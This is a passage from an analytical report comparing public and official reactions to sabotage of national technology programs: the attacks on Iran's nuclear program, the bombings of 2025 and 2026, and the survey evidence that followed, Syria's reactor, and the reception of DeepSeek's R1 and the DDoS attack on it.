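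On April 13 Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, its highest level yet and much closer to weapons grade. Rouhani called this an answer to the attackers' malice. He said they had wanted Iran to come to the nuclear talks in Vienna with empty hands, but its hands were full. The talks had begun the week before, so the decision was a bargaining move as well as a reply to sabotage.

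### Admissions, blame and more enrichment

The five cases only partly fit the routine often attributed to Iran, which is to admit little, delay assigning blame and then increase uranium enrichment.

| Damage | When Iran called it an attack | Whom it blamed | Public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered June 2010 | November 2010 | Israel and the West | None |
| Scientists killed, 2010–2012 | Usually the same day | Mainly Israel and the United States | Arrests, one execution |
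| Natanz explosion, July 2020 | After more than seven weeks | No state in its findings | A larger replacement building |
| Fakhrizadeh, November 2020 | The same day | Israel | A law expanding enrichment |
| Natanz blackout, April 2021 | The same day | Israel, a day later | Enrichment to 60 percent |

Iranian officials were slow to blame a foreign state when the damage was to machinery and they had some hope of hiding it. They did so quickly when people had been killed or, as in 2021, when the Israeli press had already done so. They were more consistent in admitting only minor damage. After the 2021 blackout, Alireza Zakani, a conservative member of parliament, said that the attack had ruined thousands of centrifuges, far more than the government had acknowledged.

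More enrichment clearly followed sabotage only in the last two cases. Iran had started enriching to nearly 20 percent in February 2010, months before anyone discovered Stuxnet. From May 2019 it exceeded the limits of the nuclear deal step by step in response to American sanctions, and no sabotage had prompted it. The decision to enrich to 60 percent is the most likely to have been a response to sabotage, because it came two days after the blackout and Rouhani himself linked the two.

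Like Kennedy after Gagarin's flight, Rouhani responded to a setback by setting a more ambitious goal, which let him act visibly without attacking anyone. But unlike a moon landing, which threatened nobody, 60 percent enrichment shortened Iran's path to a bomb and gave its enemies a stronger reason to attack again.

### Pressure from the public and from rival politicians

Most Iranians wanted attackers punished, at least in principle. Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2021) surveyed about 1,000 people by telephone two months after Fakhrizadeh's death for *Iranian Public Opinion, At the Start of the Biden Administration*. Asked what Iran should do when there was evidence of foreign involvement in the death of an important Iranian, 61 percent chose revenge, and 36 percent preferred diplomatic and legal action because revenge would only make Iran less safe. On a separate question about violations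 of Iran's borders and attacks on its ships, aircraft, facilities or personnel, 72 percent said Iran should punish those responsible, and 24 percent said it need not always respond.

The pollsters also described parliament's nuclear law and told respondents that Rouhani thought it would make other countries less likely to give Iran what it wanted. Seventy-three percent still supported the law, including 62 percent of those who strongly approved of the nuclear deal. Eighty-five percent rejected any demand to end enrichment, up from 75 percent in October 2019. Because support for punishing violations held steady, Gallagher and colleagues concluded in their 2025 report that an Iranian government would find it politically difficult not to make at least a measured response.

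That is a reasonable reading, but the survey questions did not test it directly. Respondents chose between policies and did not say whether they would turn against a leader who did nothing. The questions also assumed that evidence of foreign involvement existed, but after the July 2020 explosion the government withheld the evidence. Some respondents may have been cautious about what they told a stranger by telephone.

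Many Iranians suspected foreigners anyway. In September 2021, *Iranian Public Opinion At the Start of the Raisi Administration* (Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay, 2021) found that 76 percent of respondents believed the United States had known in advance about the previous year's explosion at Natanz, and 86 percent believed the same about the killings of scientists. Nineteen percent volunteered that the United States had caused the explosion. These answers partly reflect a general belief in American power, since the pollsters did not ask about Israel and 73 percent thought the United States had also known in advance about the 2017 terrorist attacks on Tehran. They still suggest that official vagueness did little to prevent blame.

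Rouhani became very unpopular, but sabotage was probably not the main reason. The share of Iranians with a favorable view of him fell from 36 percent in February 2021 to 21 percent in September. The Natanz blackout happened during that period, but so did a new wave of Covid-19, power cuts and severe water shortages. His favorable rating had already fallen below 50 percent by May 2019. In the February 2021 survey, seven in ten respondents said the economy would be the next president's most important challenge.

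Protests demanding revenge were small. After Fakhrizadeh's death, hardline students and other activists burned American and Israeli flags in Tehran. The authorities generally tolerate protests against Israel, so fear of the police cannot explain the low turnout, although the pandemic may have kept some people at home. Far larger crowds had protested rising fuel prices in November 2019, despite deadly repression.

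Pressure from rival politicians is much easier to document. Conservatives in parliament passed the nuclear law over Rouhani's objections, and Zakani publicized the damage at Natanz two months before a presidential election in which he became a candidate. Conservatives also used public opinion against Rouhani. The journalist Ahmad Rafat reported that *Kayhan* ran a front-page story on the American survey's finding that the public supported the law. This support probably made the law harder for Rouhani to resist, but there is no sign that the public had asked for it.

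### Syria's secret reactor

Syria's government faced a similar attack on a program that its people knew nothing about. On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in the eastern desert that American intelligence later identified as a nearly finished nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. Syria said the same day that Israeli planes had entered its airspace and dropped munitions without causing damage. President Bashar al-Assad later described the target as an unused military building. Workers cleared the site within weeks and built a new structure over it.

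Israel said nothing officially until March 2018, and its military censor kept local newspapers from reporting what they knew. Israeli leaders reasoned that Assad was less likely to retaliate if they did not publicly humiliate him. He did not retaliate, even after the United States published its evidence in April 2008. Syria kept denying that the building was a reactor, though international inspectors concluded in 2011 that it very likely was.

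Assad had never asked Syrians to take pride in the reactor, so he could deny that they had lost anything. Iran's leaders could not deny that Natanz existed, and they had promised the public steady progress there. This difference is consistent with the idea that prestige makes complete silence harder.

Syria and Iran differed in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of prestige. Syria had hidden its reactor from inspectors, so admitting what it was would have exposed a breach of its legal obligations, whereas inspectors regularly visited Natanz. Syria had nothing left to expand after losing the reactor, while Iran still had thousands of centrifuges and people who could build more. Assad had no competitive parliament, and a war with neighboring Israel would have been more dangerous for him than for Iran. The most important problem is that neither government openly struck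 back at Israel in these years, although only Iran's had made its program a national symbol.

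## The open bombing of Iran's nuclear sites, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear program that saboteurs had been secretly damaging for fifteen years. Both governments announced the strikes, so Iran could no longer choose when to call the damage an attack or whom to blame, though it could still decide how to respond and how much damage to admit. Pollsters questioned tens of thousands of Iranians over the following year, but the results of the two main surveys differ so much that it is hard to know how far to trust either.

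### Twelve days in June 2025

Israel attacked on June 13, hitting nuclear sites, missile bases and air defenses and killing senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Fereydoun Abbasi, who had survived the attack on his car in 2010, was among the dead. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) cites an estimate by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. Israel and the United States argued that Iran was getting too close to a weapon. The IAEA said it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons program.

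On June 22 American aircraft and missiles struck Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. President Donald Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's enrichment plants. The next day Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, after giving warning. Air defenses shot down nearly all of them, and nobody was hurt. Iran's Supreme National Security Council said it had used as many missiles as the Americans had used bombs. Trump publicly thanked Iran for the warning. A ceasefire began on June 24.

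The strike on the base in Qatar let Iran's leaders show their people a direct reply to the United States without giving Trump any casualties to avenge. It worked much like the tacit collusion that Carson describes, except that it was public. But Iran had also been firing missiles at Israeli cities for ten days, so nobody can tell whether the strike would have satisfied Iranians by itself.

Iranian officials contradicted each other about the damage, as they had after Stuxnet. The foreign ministry spokesman said on June 25 that the nuclear sites were badly damaged. The next day the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said the Americans had achieved nothing significant and Trump had exaggerated. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the damage serious that same day. Murphy reports that the campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

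Although the attack was public, Iran kept outsiders from checking what had survived. Parliament voted that same week to suspend cooperation with the IAEA. Almost 17 months later, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. Iran had declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on June 12, 2025, and inspectors had planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. They still do not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

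### The war of 2026

A larger war followed within a year. In January 2026 security forces crushed nationwide protests, and The Jerusalem Post cites human rights groups' estimates of more than 30,000 dead. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil is shipped. The heaviest fighting lasted 39 days and ended in a ceasefire. By late June Washington and Tehran had signed a memorandum of understanding, but American strikes on southern Iran resumed in July. In October, Murphy reports, Vice President JD Vance said that Iran would have to make a "meaningful" cut in its enrichment capacity to end the war.

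State media presented the program's survival as a victory. *Mission unaccomplished* (2026), the fifth part of a June 2026 series on Press TV, the state broadcaster's English-language channel, argued that sanctions, sabotage, assassinations and finally a full-scale war had all failed to break Iran's nuclear resilience. The secretary of the Supreme National Security Council repeated that Iran would not send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. In December Iranian diplomats in Vienna were still defending an "inalienable" right to enrich and rejecting a proposed ceiling of 3 percent, as Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) shows. After two bombing campaigns, officials had stopped celebrating new centrifuges and instead praised the program's endurance, which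 is much harder for an enemy to disprove.

### Answers by telephone

Three months after the June war, researchers at the University of Maryland surveyed about 1,000 Iranians by landline telephone. Gallagher, Mohseni and Ramsay (2025), in *Iranian Public Opinion Soon After the Twelve-Day War*, found that 56 percent of respondents wanted to expand the nuclear program and 28 percent wanted to restore it to its "current level", for a total of 84 percent who wanted to rebuild it. Another 14 percent wanted to reduce or end nuclear activities. In 2024, when the pollsters asked what Iran should do if the United States attacked, 80 percent chose to expand or rebuild.

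The parts of the total changed more than the total itself, which hardly moved. The full questionnaire, *Iranian Public Opinion Soon after the Twelve-Day War*, published by the Maryland research center CISSM, can be compared with earlier rounds. All figures are percentages.

| Answer | March 2024 | October 2024 | Autumn 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After an attack, expand nuclear activities | 63 | – | 56 |
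| After an attack, rebuild to the current level | 17 | – | 28 |
| Developing the nuclear program is very important | 74 | – | 73 |
| Developing the missile program is very important | 74 | – | 81 |
| Iran should develop both atomic bombs and nuclear power | 41 | 47 | 51 |
| Iran should punish every violation of its territory | 74 | 72 | 79 |

Support for expansion fell by 7 points after the real attack, more than sampling error would normally produce. People may respond more boldly to a hypothetical bombing than to a real one. The wording may also have confused some respondents, because after the bombing the program's "current level" could mean whatever was left of it. Gallagher and colleagues take "current level" to mean the level before the attack, which is the more natural reading given the word "rebuild".

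A narrow majority wanted a bomb for the first time in the series. Most of the increase came before the June war. The share had risen from 36 percent in July 2022 to 47 percent in October 2024, after Israel and Iran had struck each other's territory.

Respondents also thought well of Iran's performance in the war. Ninety percent called the missile attacks on Israel at least somewhat successful, and 60 percent rejected the idea that the fighting stopped because Israel and the United States had achieved all their goals. Forty-nine percent called the air defenses successful, and 49 percent called them unsuccessful. Sixty-seven percent supported the law that kept inspectors out.

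### The case of October 2024

On October 26, 2024, Israel bombed Iranian military sites in reply to a missile attack on Israel earlier that month. Iran called the damage limited and did not strike back. In the Maryland survey a year later, 55 percent of respondents said this restraint had been a mistake, and 42 percent said it had been right.

The result is weak evidence about prestige programs, because the question mentioned only damage to air defenses, which Iran had never presented as proof of national greatness. It measures disapproval of restraint after an attack of any kind. The pollsters also combined two objections by telling respondents that some people thought restraint had made Iran "look weak" and had invited a bigger attack, so someone worried about Iran's image and someone worried only about safety could give the same answer. And respondents knew that a bigger attack had followed,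 while officials in October 2024 did not know that one would.

Respondents were also less eager for retaliation in this particular case than in principle. While 79 percent wanted Iran to punish every violation, only 55 percent called the restraint a mistake, so at least 24 percent of the sample supported the general rule but did not call this exception a mistake.

The critics probably did not punish anyone, either. President Masoud Pezeshkian was in office during the restraint of 2024 and the bombing of 2025. Sixty-nine percent viewed him favorably in October 2024 and 65 percent a year later, a fall that may be due to chance. Araghchi's rating rose from 57 to 62 percent. But Khamenei, the supreme leader, made the final decisions on war and peace, and the pollsters did not ask what people thought of him, so they could have missed anger at him.

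### Answers online

GAMAAN, a research foundation in the Netherlands, surveyed 30,372 people inside Iran online between September 24 and 28, 2025. *Iranians’ Attitudes Toward the 12-Day War*, its summary of the results, reports that 44 percent held the Islamic Republic responsible for starting the war, while 33 percent blamed Israel. When asked how they felt during the fighting, 42 percent reported anger at the Islamic Republic and 30 percent reported anger at Israel.

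The two surveys took place within weeks of each other and covered many of the same subjects.

| Subject | Gallagher and colleagues, by telephone | GAMAAN, online |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 51% want bombs and nuclear power; 43% want power only | 36% want Iran to build them; 49% do not |
| Enrichment | 75% call a permanent end unacceptable | 47% would stop it to prevent another war; 36% would not |
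| Missiles | 81% call the program very important | 46% say it has made Iran safer; 43% disagree |
| Result of the war | 37% say Israel and the United States achieved all their goals | 51% say Israel achieved its objectives |
| Leaders | 65% view Pezeshkian favorably | 58% rate Khamenei's wartime performance badly; 27% rate it well |

Many of Khamenei's critics probably blamed him for bringing on a war and leaving people exposed to it, and would have welcomed a quieter policy. In GAMAAN's sample, 62 percent wanted direct negotiations with the United States, 69 percent wanted the government to stop calling for Israel's destruction, and 58 percent said the government had failed to protect the population. These answers suggest that Khamenei's low rating was not the penalty for weakness that the hypothesis predicts.

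### Why the surveys disagree

GAMAAN finds respondents through virtual private networks (VPNs), which Iranians use to get around internet censorship. GAMAAN's researchers wrote in ThePrint that about 90 percent of Iranian internet users relied on VPNs by 2025. For its 2026 survey, GAMAAN used a lower figure of 84 percent. With 85 percent of Iranians online, that means about 71 percent of the population used such tools. But nearly all the respondents came through one tool, Psiphon, which 3 to 5 million people in Iran use each day, and they chose to fill in a political questionnaire.

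The survey's respondents were an unusual group. *Iranians' Attitudes Toward the 2026 Protests and War* (Maleki, 2026) reports that before weighting, 77 percent of the sample were men and 95 percent lived in cities. It also reports that 68 percent had been to university, compared with 26 percent of the literate population aged 15 and over. The American Foreign Policy Council warns that the method may favor young, educated and urban people. It is right about education and cities but wrong about age, because only 8 percent of the sample was under 30, compared with 28 percent of the population.

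GAMAAN corrects for this by counting each rural answer about four times as heavily and each answer from someone under 30 about three and a half times as heavily. After weighting, the 31,450 answers carry about as much statistical information as 6,211 would. Weighting cannot correct for differences of opinion within a group. A villager who uses Psiphon to read banned news may think differently about the government from a neighbor of the same age and schooling who doesn't.

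Without weighting, the Maryland sample resembled the country's population more closely. Women made up 51 percent of it, rural residents 25 percent and people with at least a bachelor's degree 27 percent. But it left out homes without a landline, and the overall response rate was 50 percent. Opponents of the government may have been more likely to refuse to take part.

People surveyed by landline may be afraid to answer candidly because they cannot be sure who is calling and their number can be traced to their home. Maleki and Tamimi Arab argue in *Iran protests 2026* that telephone and face-to-face surveys show an "implausibly homogeneous Islamic and pro-regime society". The Maryland results do not fit that description very well. Sixty-one percent of respondents thought domestic mismanagement and corruption hurt the economy more than sanctions did, and 65 percent opposed confronting women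 who do not wear the hijab.

Gallagher and colleagues used a list experiment to try to measure how much fear changed people's answers. Interviewers read half the sample a list of four groups, such as neighbors and journalists, and asked how many they trusted, not which ones. The other half heard the same four plus "authorities of the Islamic Republic". The difference between the two average counts estimates the share who trust the authorities. The averages were 1.346 and 1.787, which gives 44 percent. A second list gave 46 or 47 percent. When interviewers asked directly, 52 percent said they trusted the authorities, so fear seems to have added 5 to 8 points to that figure.

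Only about 500 people heard each version, so the true effect could be near zero or more than twice as large. The experiment also tested trust, not nuclear policy. But even if support for rebuilding was overstated by 16 points, 68 percent would still favor it. Among the 22 percent of respondents who thought Iranians were generally afraid to voice political opinions, only 6 percent said they trusted the authorities, yet 60 percent wanted to rebuild or expand the program. Fear probably inflated the Maryland figures, but a majority would probably have favored rebuilding without it.

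As its own test, GAMAAN repeated online in 2026 several questions that World Values Survey interviewers had asked Iranians face to face in 2020. The answers about family, friends and work were similar, but 69 percent had told the interviewers that religion was very important in their lives, while only 22 percent said so online. Some people were surely hiding their lack of faith from the interviewers. But a gap would also appear if religious people seldom use VPNs or ignore GAMAAN's invitations, and six years of unrest and war may have changed some minds. The test confirms that the two methods give different results on sensitive subjects, but it doesn't show which one is right.

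GAMAAN asked whether the government should stop enriching "to prevent another war", while the Maryland pollsters asked about ending enrichment permanently in return for an end to sanctions. The same person could reject a permanent end but accept a pause that prevented more bombing. In the Maryland sample, 77 percent were at least open to temporary limits like those in the 2015 nuclear deal.

The questions on nuclear weapons are easier to compare. In GAMAAN's online survey, 15 percent had no opinion, while barely 1 percent of the telephone respondents did not answer. Among people who took a position, support for a bomb was about 42 percent online and 52 percent by telephone. Excluding those who took no position narrows the gap from 15 points to 10, and fear and sampling could account for the remaining difference.

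No one can work out the true national percentage from these two surveys. Changes between rounds of the same survey are more reliable than the percentages in any one round, because a constant bias distorts every round in the same direction.

### Opinion during the second war

GAMAAN repeated some of its questions between June 20 and 27, 2026. Support for building nuclear weapons had fallen from 36 to 27 percent, and opposition had risen from 49 to 59 percent. The share who thought the missile program had made Iran safer had fallen from 46 to 38 percent. Sixty percent said they had been pleased to see the Islamic Republic weakened in the war, and 24 percent said Khamenei's killing had upset them. Respondents had also lived through the January killings and an 88-day internet shutdown, so the war alone may not explain the changes.

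The government's own polling found a more cautious public than state television showed. Ali Rabiei, who had ruled out sabotage at Semnan in 2019 as government spokesman, based a confidential report for the presidency on a survey from April and May 2026. Sohrabi (2026) describes the report in *Leaked presidency report shows how Iran plans to manage record public anger*, published by Iran International, an opposition channel based abroad. About two-thirds of respondents opposed a complete shutdown of enrichment, and barely one in ten would have accepted all the American conditions. But 44 percent wanted to keep the ceasefire and continue negotiating, roughly double the share who wanted to end the talks and prepare for war.

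The leaked report does not explain how the pollsters chose their sample. Sohrabi argues that people fear giving honest answers to an official survey and that its figures for discontent are therefore minimums. The government opposes an enrichment shutdown, so by the same reasoning the survey's figure for public opposition to one could be a maximum.

More than 85 percent of the respondents were proud to be Iranian, and pride was rising. But 47 percent, and 61 percent in Tehran, had not attended any of the nightly wartime rallies. Sohrabi concludes that Iranians distinguish between defending their country and defending the Islamic Republic. If so, attacking something the government calls a national symbol may anger only people who agree that it is one.

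Pressure for a tougher response came mainly from rival politicians, as it had after the earlier sabotage. In July 2026, while American strikes continued, hardline members of parliament demanded that the government declare its agreement with Washington dead. The chief negotiator, Mohammad-Bagher Ghalibaf, replied that war and negotiation were both ways of protecting the national interest. Iran International published *US strikes hit Iran's Chabahar maritime control tower* (2026) alongside reports that two of the hardliners had just lost senior posts on parliament's national security committee, and that nearly 100,000 people had signed a petition within a day telling hardliners to visit the southern war zone themselves. The petition shows that politicians who demand retaliation can also anger the public, though its signers are not a representative sample. The outlet also reported that the president's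 son had set off a fierce debate by publicly questioning enrichment. Iranian newspapers had once seldom carried any argument about the program's value.

### Pride, anger or fear

People could want to rebuild a bombed nuclear program out of pride, to recover lost standing, out of anger, to defy the attacker, or out of fear, to deter the next attack. The surveys did not ask people why they answered as they did, but some of the answers fit one motive better than the others.

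After the bombing, the share of the Maryland sample who called the nuclear program very important barely changed, from 74 to 73 percent, while the share who said the same of missiles rose from 74 to 81 percent. If wounded pride in the nuclear program were the main force, the first figure should have risen. Missiles had hit Israel during the war, while the nuclear program had protected nobody, so the difference suggests that people wanted means of defense. Seventy-two percent said the war had shown that Iran must become much better armed. Asked which of four improvements they most wanted for their country, 28 percent chose greater safety, up from 14 percent in March 2024.

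The missiles may have gained prestige too, which makes the comparison with them an imperfect test. Most respondents thought the missiles had performed well in front of the whole world, and people can be proud of a weapon that also makes them feel safe. The totals also don't rule out a strong reaction among the most devoted. Dehghani and colleagues had classed only about one in seven Iranians as treating the program as sacred, and a change of view in such a small group would hardly show in a survey of 1,000 people.

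Much of the support for a bomb seems to come from a wish for security or bargaining power. When Gallagher and colleagues asked about a regional group whose members would renounce nuclear weapons and share enrichment plants, 56 percent of the people who wanted Iran to have a bomb supported joining. Someone who wanted the bomb mainly for national rank would have little reason to give it up to join a group of equals.

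Anger at being attacked explains the demand for punishment better than it explains the demand for a bomb. The 79 percent who wanted Iran to punish violations of its territory were the largest share in six years, but 77 percent had wanted the same in 2019, long before the bombing of Natanz. GAMAAN came closest to separating reactions to the loss of the program from reactions to the violation of the country when it asked which events of the June war had deeply upset people. Seventy-three percent named civilian deaths, 46 percent the attacks on Iranian territory, 30 percent the killing of nuclear scientists, and 22 percent the destruction of nuclear facilities. GAMAAN's sample probably contains too many opponents of the government, who would care less about its nuclear facilities, but even these respondents were twice as likely to be upset by the attacks on Iranian territory as by the destruction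 of the facilities.

Pride shows more clearly in what people refuse to give up. Three-quarters of the Maryland sample and about two-thirds of respondents in the leaked government poll rejected a permanent end to enrichment, even in exchange for lifting sanctions. Fear of another attack cannot easily explain this, because enrichment was one of the attackers' stated reasons for bombing Iran. Some respondents may have wanted to keep enrichment as a bargaining chip or a route to a bomb. But 57 percent also rejected permanent limits like those of the 2015 deal, while only 21 percent rejected such limits if they would expire. Iranian leaders had told their people for twenty years that the nation had a right to enrich, and a temporary limit leaves that claim intact.

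## DeepSeek in 2025: American alarm, Chinese pride and a cyberattack

In the last days of January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous around the world for a cheap and capable AI model, and a cyberattack disrupted its service. Americans worried about a rival's success, as they had after Sputnik. Chinese people saw an attack on a company they had just become proud of, and state media pointed to the United States. Of the setbacks considered so far, the cyberattack comes closest to sabotage of a frontier AI project, although it did little lasting harm and nobody has shown that a state was behind it.

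### The release and the market panic

DeepSeek released the model, R1, on January 20. R1 was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. It performed about as well as o1, a leading model from OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone could download and adapt it.

The claimed cost surprised people most. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, puts the cost of training V3, DeepSeek's previous model, at $5.6 million, compared with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The lower figure left out hardware, salaries and experiments, and some commentators wrongly applied it to R1. Even so, it embarrassed American companies that were spending billions on computing and the US government,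 which had restricted chip exports to keep China behind.

By Monday, January 27, DeepSeek's free app had overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American app store. That day the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17 percent of its market value, and American technology stocks together lost about $1 trillion. The day before, the investor Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*.

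RUSI attributes the fall in share prices to stronger competition for American companies and to the possibility that good models might need less computing power than investors had assumed. These are commercial reasons, so the fall was not a measure of wounded national pride. Nvidia's share price had mostly recovered within about a month, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

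President Donald Trump called DeepSeek's success a "wake-up call" for American industry. But he also said he was not concerned and that cheaper AI was "a good thing for us", according to a BBC report in Saudi Gazette's *China's DeepSeek AI under 'large-scale malicious attacks'* (2025). Eisenhower and Kennedy had to find a program to announce after Soviet successes. Trump could stay calm more easily because a week earlier he had presented Stargate, a plan by American and Japanese companies to invest $500 billion in AI infrastructure.

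Trump's National Security Council began to study DeepSeek's security implications. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had trained its model on the output of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Whether or not Sacks was right, his charge made DeepSeek's achievement look less original, as talk of stolen satellite secrets had done with Sputnik in 1957.

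### What ordinary Americans thought

Polls from the next three weeks found that Americans were worried about Chinese AI in general but had paid little attention to DeepSeek. Issues & Insights' *A 'Sputnik Moment'?* describes an online survey of 1,478 adults between January 29 and 31, at the height of the news coverage. Sixty percent were concerned that China might surpass the United States in AI, but only 28 percent were very concerned. Concern was somewhat higher among Republicans (68 percent) than Democrats (58 percent). The question did not mention DeepSeek, and the published results include no results from an earlier survey, so it is unclear how much of the concern was new.

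In the same survey, 54 percent wanted the government to invest more in AI to stay competitive with China, and 30 percent did not. The pollsters did not tell respondents how much this would cost, and doing so might have lowered support, as it had for the moon program.

In mid-February the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,076 registered voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2025) shows how few of them had followed the story:

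| Answer | ChatGPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 27% | 7% |
| Somewhat familiar | 22% | 10% |
| Heard of it, but don't know much | 32% | 26% |
| Never heard of it | 19% | 57% |

More than half of these voters had never heard of DeepSeek nearly three weeks after it supposedly gave their country a new Sputnik moment, so they could not have felt its success as a national humiliation.

The pollsters then told respondents that China's latest models were on par with American ones. ARI found that 47 percent saw this as a threat to national security, 30 percent saw it as a threat to American businesses and jobs, and 23 percent were not concerned. Respondents could not say they were only slightly worried, which probably raised the first two figures. On a separate question, 46 percent were very concerned that China's progress could threaten national security, far more than the 28 percent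 who were very concerned about China taking the lead. However, the two surveys used different wording and samples. Americans in the winter of 1957 to 1958 had also seemed more troubled by missiles than by scientific rank.

More of ARI's respondents were optimistic (47 percent) than concerned (34 percent) about the country's ability to compete in technology. Almost three-quarters wanted to restrict chip sales to China. Forty-eight percent disagreed that former president Joe Biden had done enough about China's theft of and access to American technology, while 30 percent agreed. This is the closest these polls come to measuring blame for a weak response, but party loyalty probably explains many of the answers.

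Many Americans also became DeepSeek users. Unlike Sputnik, the Chinese chatbot was something anyone with a phone could try for free. App-store rankings reflect recent downloads, so an app can rank first even if most of the country has never heard of it. The downloads show that a rival's AI success can reach the public as a useful product, which makes resentment less likely. They don't prove that users were unconcerned, since some may have wanted to see what the alarm was about.

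### Was it a Sputnik moment?

Several analysts rejected the comparison with Sputnik. *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that DeepSeek still depended on American-designed chips, whereas the Soviet Union had built Sputnik largely without American help. It adds that AI advances through many small improvements, which competitors can copy when a company publishes its models. But it warns that a later Chinese breakthrough could justify the comparison if the United States became complacent.

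RUSI also doubted that China would overtake the United States in the medium term. DeepSeek had bought its chips before American export controls covered them in October 2023, and its founder called access to chips the company's biggest challenge. Western companies already knew many of its techniques and had more computing power to apply them. RUSI thought a real Sputnik moment could come if China found a different route to advanced AI, or if it spread cheap AI through its economy so well that Americans slowly realized they had pursued the wrong goal.

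Both articles use "Sputnik moment" to mean that a rival has actually pulled ahead. Sputnik itself hardly qualifies by that standard, because the US Army could have orbited a satellite a year or more before the Soviets did. The term better describes the reaction. With both Sputnik and DeepSeek, politicians, commentators and people with money at stake were more alarmed than the general public, and the achievement was weaker evidence of overall strength than the headlines suggested.

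DeepSeek crossed no clear threshold like reaching orbit, and few people can judge whether one reasoning model equals another, which is the difficulty Barnhart had seen with AI. But in January 2025 people could go by its low price, its first place in the app store and a stock-market crash. None of these measured the model's abilities very well, but non-experts could understand them and see that others had noticed them too.

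### Celebration in China

Before its success, DeepSeek was a little-known private company, not a prestige program or one of the large Chinese firms already trying to match ChatGPT. The Chinese public took pride in it only after it succeeded. CSIS suggests that the government probably coordinated the release of R1 with announcements by three other Chinese laboratories, but gives no evidence for this.

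The Chinese reaction came quickly. Reuters' *DeepSeek's global success received by Chinese with pride and glee* (2025) quotes a military commentator who declared that American sanctions and containment in advanced technology had "completely failed". The agency compared the mood to August 2023, when the Chinese company Huawei released its high-end Mate 60 Pro phone despite American sanctions while the US commerce secretary was visiting China. State media had also treated that phone as proof that American pressure did not work.

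A magazine employee in Beijing told Reuters she was proud that DeepSeek was popular overseas, and a student said he was proud that Chinese research had become "a global sensation". Two interviews can't show how the Chinese public felt, and censorship makes online enthusiasm hard to interpret. But both people mentioned foreign admiration, as the theory of prestige would predict.

Some officials tried to moderate the celebrations. On January 29 the government media office of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, published an essay that more than 100,000 people soon read. The office wrote that whatever others could do, China could do as well or better. It also criticized people online who were too triumphant or too gloomy about Chinese technology, and urged readers to leave "the narrow prism of triumphalism". The office did not say whether it feared a later disappointment, but a government has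 less to explain after a setback if it has not promised victory.

### The cyberattack

Just after midnight on January 28 in Beijing (January 27 in the United States), DeepSeek announced that "large-scale malicious attacks" had forced it to limit new registrations temporarily. The Record's *OpenAI rival DeepSeek limits registration after ‘large-scale malicious attacks’* reports that existing users could still log in. For a time, people could register only with a Chinese mobile number. The disruption lasted several days, according to TechTarget's *NSFocus DeepSeek AI hit with well planned DDoS attacks*, and DeepSeek did not specify what kind of attack it was or who was responsible.

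DeepSeek disclosed an attack without attributing it to anyone. It could have blamed only the rush of new users, which had already put its servers under heavy load, but Baram would call that partial concealment. An attack was probably the more flattering explanation, because it implied that the service was important enough to target. Three Chinese security companies recorded hostile traffic, so there is no reason to think DeepSeek invented the attack.

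The fullest account came from XLab, a research group at Qi An Xin, one of these companies. It described a series of distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle. Global Times' *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up* (2025) describes the first three phases, and Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025) adds a fourth. The last column of the table below shows which machines a victim sees in each kind of attack.

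| January 2025 | Main method | What the victim sees |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 13 | Requests passed through intermediary computers (proxies) | The proxies |
| 20 to 26 | Small requests with a forged return address, which make public servers send large replies to the target | The public servers |
| 27 and 28 | Many more proxy requests that imitate ordinary users, along with mass password guessing | Proxies and VPN servers |
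| 30 | Two botnets, which are networks of hacked devices under one operator's control | Other people's routers and similar devices |

On January 30 the number of attack commands was more than 100 times higher than two days earlier. A second security company, NSFOCUS, reported in *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) that it detected an attack on the chatbot the day DeepSeek released R1. It also saw the attackers follow within hours when DeepSeek moved the service to a new internet address, and concluded that a professional team had planned the operation. XLab dated the first suspicious traffic to January 3, more than two weeks before R1 appeared, so anger at that model cannot explain all of it.

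### Why an American address does not identify a state

On January 29 Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, said the attack had originated in the United States, according to The Star's *Cyberattack on DeepSeek, including brute-force assault, started in US*. The BBC could not verify this. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, mentioned American addresses in its headline.

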